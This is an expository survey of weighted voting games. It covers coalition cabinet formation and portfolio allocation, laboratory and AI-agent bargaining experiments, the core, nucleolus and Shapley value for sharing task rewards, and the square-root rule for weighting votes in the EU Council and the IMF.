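Laver and colleagues tried to identify formateurs from news reports written before each government formed, but decided that this was impossible. A data set that records only the successful formateur leaves out failed attempts. After the German election of 2005, both Gerhard Schröder and Angela Merkel claimed the right to lead the government, and Merkel's talks with the Greens failed before the CDU/CSU and SPD became the only practical majority. In Belgium, forming a government after the 1979 election took seven proposals and more than 106 days, whereas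 the parties in the Baron–Ferejohn model accept the first proposal.

### Who gets in and who gets what

These studies cover only parties that are already in government. *Cabinet formation and portfolio distribution in European multi-party systems* (2016), by Cutler, de Marchi and colleagues, also includes the parties left out. Their statistical model estimates both a party's chance of entering the government and its share of posts if it does. The data come from 16 countries from 1945 onwards and exclude single-party governments. Cutler and colleagues drew 1,000 random samples, fitted the model to 80% of each and tested it on the rest. They also adjusted the sampling so that Italy, with 22% of the observations, would not dominate the results.

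In the table below, a larger number means a stronger effect. The simpler cases are those in which fewer than about eight parties are ever pivotal.

| | All cases | Simpler cases | More complex cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entering government: weight | 5.75 | 8.14 | 4.19 |
| Entering government: seats | 2.94 | 1.42 | 5.13 |
| Share of posts: weight | 1.32 | 0.73 | −0.02 |
| Share of posts: seats | 5.43 | 4.91 | 7.17 |

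Across all cases, a rise of ten percentage points in a party's share of the weight, with its seats unchanged, raises its odds of entering the government by about 78%. The same rise in its share of seats, with its weight unchanged, raises the odds by 34%. Weight matters most in the simpler cases, which are typical of postwar Western Europe. When there are many parties, seats predict better, perhaps because party leaders find the possible coalitions as hard to work out as researchers do.

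Once a party is in government, its share of posts depends far more on its seats than on its weight. Cutler and colleagues conclude that weight has no effect on the division of posts. This conclusion fits the complex cases well but is a little too strong for the full data, where the estimate for weight is about a quarter of the estimate for seats.

This result is hard for bargaining models to explain, since a party strong enough to enter a government should also be able to demand more posts. Cutler and colleagues suggest that parties bargain mainly over policy and turn to posts only at the end. Post-election negotiations last an average of 86 days in the Netherlands and 61 in Belgium, and judging by press reports, party leaders spend most of this time on a joint programme. A party with a lot of weight may therefore use that weight to win policy concessions, which a count of ministers does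 not measure.

Other researchers have tried to explain why parties would choose a proportional division. Albert Falcó-Gimeno and Indridi Indridason describe it as an obvious solution that saves the leaders one more argument in a complicated negotiation. Royce Carroll and Gary Cox point to pre-election alliances, in which each partner has a reason to campaign hard if it knows that its posts will depend on its seats. In Anna Bassi's model, the parties compete for the right to make the proposal, and their bargaining removes the advantage of having it. A deal must also satisfy all of a party's legislators, not just its leader, so a party with more legislators needs more posts.

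Theorists are also changing the assumption, built into weighted voting games, that every government is worth the same. *Multiplicity and Uniqueness of Stationary Expected Payoffs in Coalitional Bargaining* (Evdokimov, 2026) includes an application in which a government's value depends on how well its members' expertise fits the ministries. Evdokimov shows that models of this kind can have several sets of expected payoffs, even with three players, and gives conditions that guarantee only one. This matters for testing because a model with several possible predictions is harder to refute.

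### Cabinets outside postwar Western Europe

Most of these studies rely on nearly the same countries and period. *Is there a Prime Ministerial Party Advantage in Portfolio Allocation?* (Bormann, Golder and Jang, November 2025) compares the usual cases with three new sets of coalition governments and estimates whether the prime minister's party receives more posts than its share of the government's seats would suggest.

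| Sample | Coalition cabinets | Effect of holding the prime ministership |
|---|---|---|
| 14 Western European countries, postwar | 344 | Slightly negative or none |
| 57 other cases worldwide, postwar | 476 | Positive |
| 22 European democracies, 1919–1939 | 285 | Positive, and the largest |
| Indian states | 111 | Positive |

The positive effects remained when Bormann and colleagues compared only parties in the same country, or only parties in the same cabinet. The effects also remained statistically significant in most further checks, although they fell just short of significance in three of the checks for India.

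Geography alone cannot explain the difference. Bormann and colleagues also found a bonus in the usual Western European countries between the wars. The small postwar disadvantage disappeared when they added Greece, the United Kingdom and the French Fourth Republic to the usual 14 countries. They do not know why the postwar Western European cases are unusual.

The objection about the prime minister's post is weaker here. The post could account for part of the bonus in the new samples, but the same objection applies to the 14 usual countries, where there is no bonus. The post could explain the difference only if cabinets elsewhere were much smaller, so that a single post was a larger share of the total.

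Bormann and colleagues' results show that Gamson's law is less general than decades of European studies suggested. Several theorists had designed models specifically to explain why the prime minister's party has no advantage, and those models now fail in most of the world. The results do not confirm the Baron–Ferejohn model either, because it predicts a large bonus for that party everywhere.

### Experiments with people

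A researcher who does not know who the formateur was could also confuse the Baron–Ferejohn model with proportional division when using cabinet data. In the Bundestag example, the CDU/CSU has an expected payoff of 3/9 under the Baron–Ferejohn model and is in government 5/9 of the time, so its average share when it governs is 3/9 divided by 5/9, or 60%. By the same calculation, the SPD averages 40% and the Greens 20%. These are exactly the shares they would receive if every coalition divided its posts in proportion to weight. In the model, formateurs receive more than this and partners less, but the differences cancel out on average.

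In a laboratory, the experimenter selects the proposer at random and knows who it is. The experimenter can also change the number of votes each person has without changing which coalitions win. For example, three people with 49, 49 and 2 votes play the same game as three people with one vote each. Gamson's law predicts that a person with 49 votes who forms a coalition with the person with 2 will take 96% of the money. The bargaining models predict that the 2 votes are worth as much as the 49, so changing the numbers should have no effect.

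*Gamson's Law versus non-cooperative bargaining theory* (Fréchette, Kagel and Morelli, 2005) used three-player games of this kind, in which nobody could win alone. It compared Gamson's law with the Baron–Ferejohn model and with demand bargaining, in which players take turns stating how much they want for joining a coalition. Both bargaining models predicted the effect of changing the votes better than Gamson's law did, but proposers had a much smaller advantage than the Baron–Ferejohn model predicts.

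The same researchers reached a similar conclusion in *Nominal Bargaining Power, Selection Protocol and Discounting in Legislative Bargaining*, where players voted on proposals they could not amend. Partners often refused the small shares that they would accept under the model, which limited how much a proposer could keep. The researchers also simulated agents who followed the Baron–Ferejohn model exactly. When they analysed the results with the methods used for cabinets, Gamson's law appeared to hold, because agents with more votes were more likely to make the proposal.

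Not all experiments favour the bargaining models. In an earlier experiment, groups had five rounds to reach agreement and received nothing if they failed. Members of the winning coalition divided the money in proportion to their votes, or more evenly.

Fréchette, Kagel and Morelli (2005), in *Behavioral Identification in Coalitional Bargaining*, compared groups that used the Baron–Ferejohn procedure with groups that used demand bargaining. The choice of procedure changed how players divided the money much less than the large difference expected in theory. This suggests that researchers will have difficulty inferring the bargaining procedure from data on cabinets, since it is hard to identify from the results even in a laboratory, where they know which procedure was used.

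People may also think a player with more votes is stronger even when the extra votes don't affect who can win, a mistake known as the power illusion. In one experiment it affected only inexperienced players, but in another it persisted after players had practised. If experienced politicians are less prone to the illusion, it is unlikely to be the main reason why parties' shares of cabinet posts follow their shares of seats.

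A more plausible reason is that a party with 49 seats has to satisfy its members, who expect jobs, and its voters, who can see how many ministries it got, while a laboratory player with 49 votes is one person without these pressures. The experiments therefore test the logic of the weighted voting game more cleanly than data on cabinets do, but they leave out some of the pressures that may produce Gamson's law.

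Laboratory players do respond when a rule change affects who can win. In the game [5; 3, 2, 2], the player with weight 3 has a veto. Adding a player with weight 1 and keeping the quota at 5 removes the veto, because the other three can now win together. Each player with weight 2 then has a Shapley–Shubik index of 1/4 instead of 1/6, even though its share of the total weight has fallen. When experimenters added a fourth player to a three-player game with a veto, the players who had lacked a veto likewise gained.

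## Dividing the reward of a task among agents

Suppose the five robots with 3, 2, 2, 1 and 1 hours of battery life earn €900 for a job that takes 5 robot-hours. If they divide the money by the Shapley–Shubik index, the share of joining orders in which each robot is pivotal, they receive €360, €210, €210, €60 and €60. But the 3-hour robot and the two 1-hour robots receive only €480 in total, and they could do the job without the others and keep all €900.

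### The core

The core is the set of divisions that no coalition could improve on by leaving. Let the reward be 1, let p_i be player i's payoff, and let p(S) be the total payoff of the members of coalition S. A division is in the core if p(S) ≥ 1 for every winning coalition S.

The core is empty unless at least one player has a veto. Suppose a division gives something to a player without a veto. The other players can win without that player and currently receive less than the whole reward, so they would gain by leaving. A division in the core must therefore give the whole reward to veto players, which is impossible if there are none. If there are veto players, every such division is in the core, because every winning coalition contains all of them and already receives the whole reward.

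For the five robots, the core depends on how long the job takes:

| Robot-hours needed | Robots with a veto | Core |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or 6 | None | Empty |
| 7 | The 3-hour robot | The 3-hour robot gets everything |
| 8 | The 3-hour robot and both 2-hour robots | Any split among these three |
| 9 | All five | Any division |

For a 7-hour job, the 3-hour robot gets all the money, although it needs at least 4 hours of help. A 2-hour robot gets nothing because the other four could do the job without it.

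The Shapley value is less extreme than the core. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives a three-player example in which one player gets everything in the core but only 2/3 under the Shapley value, with 1/6 for each of the others. The game [5; 3, 2, 2] gives the same shares. The paper explains that the Shapley value measures each agent's average contribution, while the core reflects what each agent can insist on.

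### The least core and the nucleolus

If the core is empty, the agents can still choose a division that minimizes the incentive to leave. The deficit of a coalition S is v(S) − p(S), the amount it would gain by leaving. The least core is the set of divisions that minimize the largest deficit.

When the job takes 5 hours, no division can make the largest deficit smaller than 4/9 of the reward. Giving the robots 3/9, 2/9, 2/9, 1/9 and 1/9 achieves this minimum, because every minimal winning coalition then receives exactly 5/9 and would gain 4/9 by leaving.

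No division can give every winning team more than 5/9 of the reward. Montero's probabilities for the Bundestag put every party in government 5/9 of the time. If the same probabilities are used to choose one of the five minimal winning teams of robots, each robot is on the chosen team 5/9 of the time, so the team's average payoff is 5/9 of the reward, however the robots divide it. At least one team must therefore receive 5/9 or less.

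This is also the only division in the least core. If no team receives less than the average of 5/9, every team must receive exactly 5/9. The two 2-hour robots then receive equal payoffs, because each completes a team with the 3-hour robot. The two 1-hour robots also receive equal payoffs, because each completes a team with the 2-hour robots. Since a 2-hour robot can replace both 1-hour robots in a team with the 3-hour robot, it receives twice as much as one of them. A team of two 2-hour robots and a 1-hour robot therefore receives five times a 1-hour robot's payoff. Since the team receives 5/9, each 1-hour robot receives 1/9.

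In other games the least core contains many divisions, and the nucleolus selects one. The deficits of all coalitions under each division are listed from largest to smallest. The nucleolus is the division whose list has the lowest first entry, then the lowest second entry among the divisions that tie on the first, and so on. David Schmeidler introduced it in 1969 and proved that every game of this kind has exactly one nucleolus.

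If the job takes 8 hours, for example, the least core contains every split of the reward among the three robots with a veto. The nucleolus gives each of them €300, although one has 3 hours and the others have 2. Any other split would give at least one of them less than €300, which would raise its deficit as a coalition of one.

For the 5-hour job, the nucleolus happens to pay each robot in proportion to its battery life:

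| | Equal shares | Shapley value | Nucleolus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-hour robot | €180 | €360 | €300 |
| Each 2-hour robot | €180 | €210 | €200 |
| Each 1-hour robot | €180 | €60 | €100 |
| Total for a 3+2 team | €360 | €570 | €500 |
| Total for the 3+1+1 team | €540 | €480 | €500 |
| Total for a 2+2+1 team | €540 | €480 | €500 |
| Most that any team could gain by leaving | €540 | €420 | €400 |

### Choosing between the divisions

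Elkind and Pasechnik associate the Shapley value with fairness and the nucleolus with stability. If one company owns all the robots in a team and wants to know how much each contributes, the Shapley value is the natural choice, since the robots won't leave to form a rival team. If five companies own one robot each, some of them may try to do the job without the others, and the nucleolus minimises their incentive to do so.

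However, any minimal winning team could still gain €400 by leaving, so the companies need a binding contract under either division. The difference between €400 and €420 is also small. In this game, the stability argument is much stronger against equal shares than against the Shapley value.

The nucleolus can give nothing to agents that are useful but replaceable. For the 7-hour job, it gives the whole reward to the 3-hour robot, so the owners of the other robots have no reason to take part. The Shapley value gives a share to every robot that is ever pivotal.

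### Computing the nucleolus

Finding the core is easy even if the weights are large, because it only requires checking which players have a veto. But according to Elkind and Pasechnik, finding the least core or the nucleolus is NP-hard. A fast algorithm can approximate the least core to any desired accuracy, but none can approximate the nucleolus within any constant factor unless all NP problems have fast solutions. This is because even deciding whether the nucleolus gives a particular player nothing is NP-hard.

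These results depend on large weights. In 2008, Elkind and Pasechnik found an algorithm whose running time grows only polynomially with the number of players and the largest weight. It solves a series of linear programs, which minimise a quantity subject to linear conditions. The first program minimises the largest deficit, and the algorithm identifies the coalitions that have this deficit in every optimal solution. The second program fixes the payoffs of these coalitions and minimises the largest deficit among the rest. At most n programs are needed for n players. The first program is enough for the five robots because it has only one solution.

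Each program has a condition for every coalition, which is too many to list. The ellipsoid method, a standard technique for linear programs, avoids the list. It needs only a subroutine that checks a proposed division and, if the division breaks a condition, finds one that it breaks. For small weights, dynamic programming can do this. Let P(j, w) be the lowest total payoff of any coalition that has total weight w and contains only players from the first j. Then

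P(j + 1, w) = min {P(j, w), p_{j+1} + P(j, w − w_{j+1})},

by the same reasoning as for the power indices. When the five robots divide €900 by the Shapley value, the calculation ends with these figures for the winning coalitions:

| Total robot-hours | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest total payoff | €480 | €540 | €690 | €840 | €900 |

The lowest figure is €480, so the most any team could gain by leaving is €420.

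The later programs must also distinguish the coalitions with fixed payoffs from the others, and there may be too many fixed ones to store. Elkind and Pasechnik count them instead. For each total weight, the computer records several of the lowest payoffs and how many coalitions receive each one. If a proposed division has the same largest deficits as the earlier solution, with the same number of coalitions at each, then the coalitions must also be the same.

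The algorithm also works for tasks with a fixed number of quotas, such as the fire job that needs both detection and water. It then keeps a separate total for each resource.

### Stability with several teams

Elkind and colleagues define a core for coalition structures, for games in which several teams, rather than just one, can each earn a reward of 1 for their own members. An outcome consists of a division of the agents into teams and a payoff for each agent. It is stable if the members of every coalition that could win, whether or not it is one of the teams, already receive at least 1 in total.

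A game can have a stable outcome of this kind even if its ordinary core is empty. With weights 1, 1 and 2 and a quota of 2, the core is empty because no agent has a veto. But if the heavy agent works alone and the two light agents work together and share their reward equally, nobody can gain by leaving.

If the quota is more than half the total weight, only one team can win, and the two kinds of core are empty in exactly the same games. Allowing several teams therefore does not help the five robots when the job takes 5 hours.

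A stable outcome always exists if the agents can divide into teams that each have a total weight of exactly q, the quota. Giving each agent i a payoff of w_i/q makes this division stable. Each team's payoffs then total 1. Any other winning coalition S has a total weight of at least q, so it already receives w(S)/q ≥ 1 and cannot gain by leaving. The six agents with 5, 4, 3, 3, 2 and 1 units and a quota of 6 meet this condition, so these payoffs make their best division into teams stable even against groups that leave together.

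Five agents of weight 1 with a quota of 2 have no stable outcome. Stability would require every pair to receive at least 1. There are ten pairs and each agent belongs to four of them, so the pairs' payoffs add up to four times the total payoff. The total would have to be at least 10/4 = 2.5, but the agents can complete only two tasks. The agent left without a partner can always offer to join an agent in a pair for a smaller share than that agent's current partner receives. A sixth agent would make a stable outcome possible, because the agents could then form three pairs and receive 1/2 each.

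A division of the reward can be stable even when the agents cannot be split into coalitions whose weights each equal the quota. With weights 2, 2 and 1 and a quota of 2, the two heavy agents can work alone and receive 1 each. The light agent gets nothing and cannot offer either of them a better deal.

### Why stability is hard to check

When agents can form several teams, even deciding whether a stable outcome exists is NP-hard. Elkind and colleagues prove this with the same construction that shows the best division into teams is hard to find. They start from Partition, the problem of deciding whether a list of numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. The numbers become the agents' weights, and the quota is half their total. They exclude lists with a number larger than the quota, since these have no equal split.

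A stable outcome exists exactly when the list has an equal split. If there is one, the agents can form two teams that each exactly meet the quota, which makes a stable outcome possible. If there isn't, at most one team can win. Some agent must receive part of that team's reward, but the other agents have at least half the total weight, so they can win without that agent and keep its share.

Checking whether a proposed outcome is stable is also hard. It is easy to verify that a given team would gain by leaving, but finding such a team may require a long search. The team must have enough total weight to win, and its members' payoffs must add up to less than 1, so finding it is a form of the knapsack problem. If the weights are small, one can use the table for P(j, w) to find such a team quickly. With the table and a linear program, one can also find stable payoffs for a given division into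 teams or prove that there are none.

The number of possible divisions remains a problem, but Elkind and colleagues describe a quick way to reject many of them. If the agents outside the winning teams have enough weight to replace a member of one, that member must receive nothing in a stable outcome. Otherwise, its teammates could replace it and keep its share. If these unpaid agents can win together, no payoffs can make the division stable. For example, if the five agents of weight 1 form two pairs, the fifth agent can replace any of the others. All five would then have to receive nothing, although any two of them can win.

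### Rewards for partial output

A weighted voting game pays nothing for an unfinished task. Suppose instead that a client pays 1 for each hour of work up to a limit of E hours, as might happen with mowing a lawn. A team S with w(S) hours then earns the smaller of E and w(S). Yamazaki and Matsui (2025), in *On Computing the Shapley Value in Bankruptcy Games*, show that, for whole-number weights, this reward is a sum of weighted voting games:

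min {E, w(S)} = v_1(S) + v_2(S) + ... + v_E(S),

where v_q(S) is 1 if w(S) ≥ q and 0 otherwise. A team with 3 hours, for example, meets the quotas 1, 2 and 3 but no higher ones, so it wins three of the games and earns 3.

Because the Shapley value is additive, each agent's payoff is the sum of its Shapley–Shubik indices for all the quotas from 1 to E. For the five robots and a limit of 5 hours, the number of joining orders, out of 120, in which each robot is pivotal is:

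| Quota | 3-hour robot | Each 2-hour robot | Each 1-hour robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| 2 | 36 | 36 | 6 |
| 3 | 52 | 22 | 12 |
| 4 | 44 | 24 | 14 |
| 5 | 48 | 28 | 8 |
| Total | 204 | 134 | 64 |
| Payoff (total ÷ 120) | 1.70 | 1.12 | 0.53 |
| Share of the reward | 34.0% | 22.3% | 10.7% |

Partial credit raises a 1-hour robot's share from 6.7% to 10.7%, close to its 11.1% of the total hours. Yamazaki and Matsui prove that the payoffs are exactly proportional to the weights when the limit is half the total weight, which would be 4.5 hours here. A lower limit can make the shares much more equal. For example, if the client pays for only one hour, each robot receives 20%.

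The same calculation divides the assets of a bankrupt company. Suppose five creditors claim €3 million, €2 million, €2 million, €1 million and €1 million, and €5 million is left. If they arrive in random order and each collects its full claim until the money runs out, their average payments are the payoffs in the table, in millions of euros. Barry O'Neill studied this rule in 1982. Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler showed in 1985 that the nucleolus of the bankruptcy game gives a division described in the Babylonian Talmud.

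In the bankruptcy game, a coalition can count only on what is left after everyone else has collected in full. In the lawn game, a team can earn money for all its hours, up to the limit the client pays for. The two games have the same Shapley value. This value is always in the core of the bankruptcy game, but the core of the lawn game is empty if no single robot has more hours than the limit but the robots together do. Each robot could then earn full payment for its hours by working alone, and these payments add up to more than the total reward. Whether a stable division exists therefore depends on what a group can expect if it leaves, as well as on the total reward.

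Partial credit also makes the Shapley value easier to estimate by sampling. In an all-or-nothing task, a robot may be pivotal so rarely that a sample includes no such case. With partial credit, a robot that comes first in an order gets credit for all its hours, up to the limit, so its average payoff is at least 1/n of that amount. If the limit is at least half the total weight, about 74,000 random orders are enough to estimate a robot's payoff to within 1% of its true value with 95% confidence, however many robots there are. Exact calculation is still hard when the numbers are large.

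### Agents that learned to negotiate

These theories explain little about how agents reach an agreement. Bachrach and colleagues provided some evidence in 2020 with experiments in which five small neural networks learned to negotiate over one reward with a quota of 15.

In one version, a randomly chosen agent proposed a team and a division of the reward. If every member accepted, the game ended. Otherwise, it either continued with a new random proposer or ended with no reward for anyone. In the other version, the agents moved around a 15-by-15 grid and formed teams by standing in the same coloured area. Each agent demanded a share of the reward, and a team succeeded when it had enough weight and its members' demands added up to no more than the reward.

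The agents trained on 150 sets of weights over 500,000 games and then played with 50 sets they had not seen. Bachrach and colleagues compared them with scripted bots in the version with proposals. One kind of bot proposed divisions in proportion to the weights and judged other proposals by the same standard. The other kind did the same with the Shapley values. Each bot played with four learning agents.

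| Player | Average share of the reward |
|---|---|
| Learning agent among four others | 0.203 |
| Bot using Shapley values | 0.185 |
| Bot using weights | 0.178 |

The first figure is slightly too high for an average over all five positions, because five agents who share a reward of 1 cannot average more than 0.2 each. The bots were also weak opponents. They chose their teams at random, and they accepted an offer equal to their own idea of a fair share only half the time. Bachrach and colleagues acknowledge that better bots might beat the learning agents.

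In both versions, the agents' average rewards were close to their Shapley values. The match was worst when power was very unequal: strong agents received more than weak ones, but the gap was smaller than the gap between their Shapley values. The match improved when the weights varied less, but this is less impressive because almost any reasonable rule gives nearly equal agents about 20% each. Bachrach and colleagues did not compare the rewards with the nucleolus, which might have fitted equally well.

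Difficulty in working out Shapley values did not cause the deviations. A smaller neural network learned to predict the values accurately from examples, and telling the negotiating agents everyone's Shapley value did not change the pattern. Each agent was trying to maximise its own reward under particular rules while its opponents were also learning, which need not lead to a fair division.

Bachrach and colleagues also calculated what perfectly rational agents would do if the number of rounds were fixed. One of their examples is equivalent to [5; 2, 2, 1, 1, 1], the game for a two-thirds majority in the Bundestag. With ten rounds, each strong player expects 31.5% of the reward and each weak player 12.4%. The Shapley values are 30% and 13.3%, while the nucleolus gives 28.6% and 14.3%. The rational outcome also changes with the number of rounds, which is not a factor in either the Shapley value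 or the nucleolus.

The heaviest agent's share also fell sharply when it started further from the coloured areas, because the others had time to form a team without it.

### Experiments with language models

Later studies have used language models as the agents, but none of those described here let models with unequal weights bargain freely over a reward. In *Shapley-Coop*, Hua, Chen and colleagues (2025) prompted models to estimate their contributions and negotiate payments to one another. In the simplest of the three settings, one agent loses 1 by pulling a lever so that another can escape and earn 10. The Shapley value gives each a net gain of 4.5, so the second agent should pay the first 5.5. The other settings were a battle game and a simulated software project. None of the three settings had a quota that several rival teams could meet.

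*Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems* (2026) proposes estimating Shapley values before the work begins. The system would predict each agent's contribution, subtract the cost of running it, and use the result to decide which agents to contact. The system would therefore use the Shapley value to choose a team as well as to divide the reward.

In *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) let six agents based on models from 2024 sort themselves into groups to answer questions. With an ordinary prompt, 41.8% of the trials ended with no agent preferring to switch groups, compared with 73.2% when the prompt led the agents through the groups' skills and coordination costs. But each group's value was split equally among its members, so the agents had nothing to bargain over. The stability test relied on the agents' stated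 preferences and considered only moves by single agents, whereas the core also considers groups that leave together.

The experiment closest to a weighted voting game is in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026). Three copies of a model represented different groups and had one vote each. They voted on a plan from a fixed list, so they could not divide a reward as they liked. In games where the groups' interests conflicted, GPT-4.1 agents passed 15 of 24 proposals under majority rule, and each of the 15 left at least one group worse off than if the vote had failed. Under unanimity they passed only two, both of which benefited every group.

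A second model, Qwen3-Next-80B, then played 60 games under unanimity. The agent whose group was at risk always asked for a plan that would benefit all three groups, but such a plan passed in only six games. The number rose to 31 when the proposer also saw how many groups each plan would benefit. Voters used their veto to block every proposal that would have harmed the group at risk. They also approved every proposal that would benefit all three groups, so these plans failed to pass only because the proposer didn't put them to a vote.

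Agents that bargain with people may also receive less because they are seen as AI. Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, had groups of three divide 12 points, with any two players able to make a deal. All 2,234 participants were human, but their opponents saw some of them labelled as AI. In mixed groups, players labelled as AI earned about 18% less per round than those labelled as human, although everyone had the same voting power. Most of the gap came from smaller payoffs within the deals they joined, and the rest from being left out of deals more often.

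## Choosing weights and a quota to distribute power

The founders of an international body may know how much influence each member should have, but they still have to find weights and a quota that produce it. Giving members votes in rough proportion to their size can leave their influence far from what the founders intended.

In the European Economic Community's Council of Ministers of 1958, West Germany, France and Italy had 4 votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands 2 each, and Luxembourg 1. A proposal from the European Commission needed 12 of the 17 votes, so the game was [12; 4, 4, 4, 2, 2, 1]. Luxembourg could be pivotal only if the other countries in favour had exactly 11 votes, which was impossible because they all had even numbers of votes. It was therefore a dummy, even though its share of the votes (6%) was much larger than its share of the population (about 0.2%). *Standard Voting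 Power Indexes Do Not Work* (Gelman, Katz and Bafumi, 2004) gives a similar example with weights of 12, 9, 6 and 2, where the last player can never decide a majority vote because the other weights are all multiples of 3.

A quota of 13 would have made Luxembourg as powerful as Belgium or the Netherlands. A winning coalition could then have left out one large country or any two of the three small ones, but no more.

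Banzhaf found the same problem in Nassau County, next to New York City. In 1964 its board of supervisors used the game [58; 31, 31, 28, 21, 2, 2]. Any two of the three heaviest players have at least 59 votes, while one of them and all three lighter players have at most 56. The three lighter players, including the one with 21 votes, therefore had no power.

### The square-root rule

In 1946 Penrose looked for weights that would give every citizen of every country the same influence on an international council. A citizen affects the council's decision only if the citizen's vote decides the national result and the country's vote decides the result in the council.

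Suppose that a country has N citizens, where N is odd, and that each independently votes yes or no with equal probability. One citizen decides the national result only if the others split evenly, which has the probability

C(N − 1, (N − 1)/2) / 2^(N−1) ≈ √(2/(πN)).

For nine citizens, the exact probability is 0.273 and the approximation gives 0.266. For a million citizens it is about 1 in 1,250, and for four million it is half that.

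Suppose also that the country's minister always votes with the national majority and cannot split the country's votes. If β′ is the country's absolute Banzhaf index in the council, each citizen's chance of deciding the final result is

β′ × √(2/(πN)).

Citizens of different countries have equal indirect voting power only if each country's voting power in the council, β′, is proportional to √N, where N is its population. When a council has many members and none dominates, power is usually roughly proportional to weight, so the simplest solution is to make the weights proportional to √N. A country with 80 million people would then have four times the weight of a country with 5 million, instead of 16 times.

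A second argument leads to the same weights. Citizens who disagree with their minister's vote cancel out an equal number who agree, so the minister represents only the margin between the two groups. If N citizens vote independently, each equally likely to vote yes or no, the average margin is about √(2N/π) people, which also grows with √N. Życzkowski and Słomczyński (2011), in *Square root voting system, optimal threshold and π*, attribute to Morriss the related result that square-root weights with a quota of half the total weight minimise the average number of citizens who disagree with the council's decision.

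They illustrate the advantage with a union of seven states, three with 1 million people, three with 16 million and one with 49 million. The square-root weights are 1, 4 and 7. A proposal has the support of 39% of the union, made up of 25 million people in the largest state, 4 million in each medium state and two-thirds of the people in each small state. The largest state and the three small ones therefore vote yes. With weights proportional to population, the proposal passes by 52 to 48, but with square-root weights it gets only 10 of 22 votes and fails.

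Other examples favour weighting by population. If 8.1 million people in each medium state support a proposal and nobody elsewhere does, only 24% of the union wants it. It passes with square-root weights, by 12 to 10, but fails with population weights, by 48 to 52. Since individual examples can favour either weighting, the case for the square-root rule depends on the average over all possible votes, and therefore on the coin-toss assumption.

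Square-root weights also do not restore the influence that citizens lose when each country votes as a bloc. Gelman (2003), in *Forming Voting Blocs and Coalitions as a Prisoner's Dilemma*, calculates that each of nine people decides a direct majority vote 27.3% of the time. If they form three groups of three, each voting as a bloc, the figure falls to 25%.

### The Jagiellonian compromise

Square-root weights produce square-root power only if the quota is right. In 2004 Wojciech Słomczyński and Karol Życzkowski, of the Jagiellonian University in Kraków, proposed a system for the EU Council that combines these weights with a quota chosen to make each country's normalised Banzhaf index match its share of the weight. The press called it the Jagiellonian compromise. For M countries with populations N_1 to N_M, their formula for the quota, as a share of the total weight, is

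q = ½ × [1 + √(N_1 + ... + N_M) / (√N_1 + ... + √N_M)].

If each country votes yes or no at random, the total weight in favour roughly follows a bell curve centred on one half. The formula puts the quota one standard deviation above the centre, where the curve is almost straight, so the number of coalitions that a country can turn from losing to winning is almost exactly proportional to its weight.

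In the union of seven states, the formula gives a quota of ½ × (1 + 10/22), or 16 of the 22 votes. The table compares the normalised Banzhaf indices under this quota with those under a simple majority.

| State | Share of square-root weight | Power: population weights, simple majority | Power: square-root weights, 12 of 22 | Power: square-root weights, 16 of 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49 million people | 31.8% | 71.1% | 42.9% | 34.9% |
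| Each with 16 million | 18.2% | 6.0% | 16.2% | 18.1% |
| Each with 1 million | 4.5% | 3.6% | 2.9% | 3.6% |

The match is fairly close with seven states and improves as the number of states grows. For the 27 EU members of 2010, which included the United Kingdom, the formula gives 61.6%. Życzkowski and Słomczyński also derive a simpler version, ½ + 1/√(πM), by averaging over all possible distributions of population. It gives 60.9% for 27 members and does not need updating when populations change.

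The EU's present double majority gives extra power to large states through the population condition and to small states through the condition on the number of states, at the expense of medium-sized ones. The compromise would shift power back to the medium-sized states. It would also make laws somewhat easier to pass, because about 16% of possible coalitions would win, compared with 11% under the double majority with 2014 populations. Poland argued for square-root weights in 2007, but the governments chose the double majority.

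Grimmett (2018), in *On influence and compromise in two-tier voting systems*, accepts that the compromise follows from clear principles but finds the case for its exact quota weak. The calculations support a range of quotas about equally well, including a simple majority, which gives individual citizens the most influence. In the example of the seven states, raising the quota from 12 to 16 reduces the largest state's absolute Banzhaf index from 45/64 to 29/64 but leaves each small state's index at 3/64, so the small states gain a larger share of the power without deciding any more votes. Grimmett concludes that politicians should choose the quota, with advice from theorists.

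### Voters who influence one another

The coin-toss model predicts very close elections in large countries. With a million voters, the average margin would be about 800 votes, or 0.08% of the total. Gelman and colleagues compared this prediction with US presidential results by state, elections to Congress and state legislatures, and European national elections. If the percentage margin is proportional to n^α, where n is the number of voters, the model implies that α is −0.5. For the presidential results from 1960 to 2000, α was −0.16, and in all the other data it was also closer to 0 than to −0.5.

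Gelman and colleagues conclude that a voter's chance of deciding an election with n voters falls roughly as 1/n^0.9, so weights should be almost proportional to population. A country with 80 million people would then have about 12 times the weight of one with 5 million.

The model fails because scandals, recessions and other events sway many voters at once. To test this explanation, researchers removed the national swings from the presidential results and assigned congressional districts to states at random, which removed regional patterns. In this artificial data, α was −0.494. The square-root rule therefore follows from its assumptions, but real voters are not independent.

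Grimmett shows that the choice of weights depends heavily on how citizens are assumed to vote. In Straffin's model, where every level of support is equally likely, a citizen in a country of N citizens decides the national result with probability 1/N, and the weights should be proportional to population. If support is always close to either one-third or two-thirds, this probability shrinks exponentially as N grows, while the average margin is still proportional to N. The two arguments for the square-root rule then lead to different weights.

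Życzkowski and Słomczyński reply that correlations between voters differ from issue to issue and change over time, so a designer cannot easily build them into a lasting rule. That variation is a good reason not to base the weights on last year's opinion polls. They also cite an argument by the mathematician Werner Kirsch that these correlations are weakening. But assuming that voters are independent moves votes from large countries to small ones, and the data that contradict this assumption include almost a century of elections to the US House of Representatives.

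Correlations across borders have the opposite effect. *Optimal Weights in a Two-Tier Voting System with Mean-Field Voters* (2021) considers voters who influence one another weakly and equally, whatever country they live in. Each country's best weight is then a square-root term plus a constant that is the same for all countries, which favours small countries more than the square-root rule does. *Collective Bias Models in Two-Tier Voting Systems and the Democracy Deficit* (2021) allows for shared opinions within and across countries, and finds that the theoretically best weights can be negative. The right weights for the EU therefore depend on how much more its citizens agree with their compatriots than with other Europeans.

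### Votes that follow money

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) weights its members' votes mainly by their financial subscriptions. Each of its 191 members has the same number of basic votes, plus one vote for every 100,000 units of its subscription, measured in the IMF's own unit of account. The IMF calls this subscription a quota, which is different from the quota of a weighted voting game.

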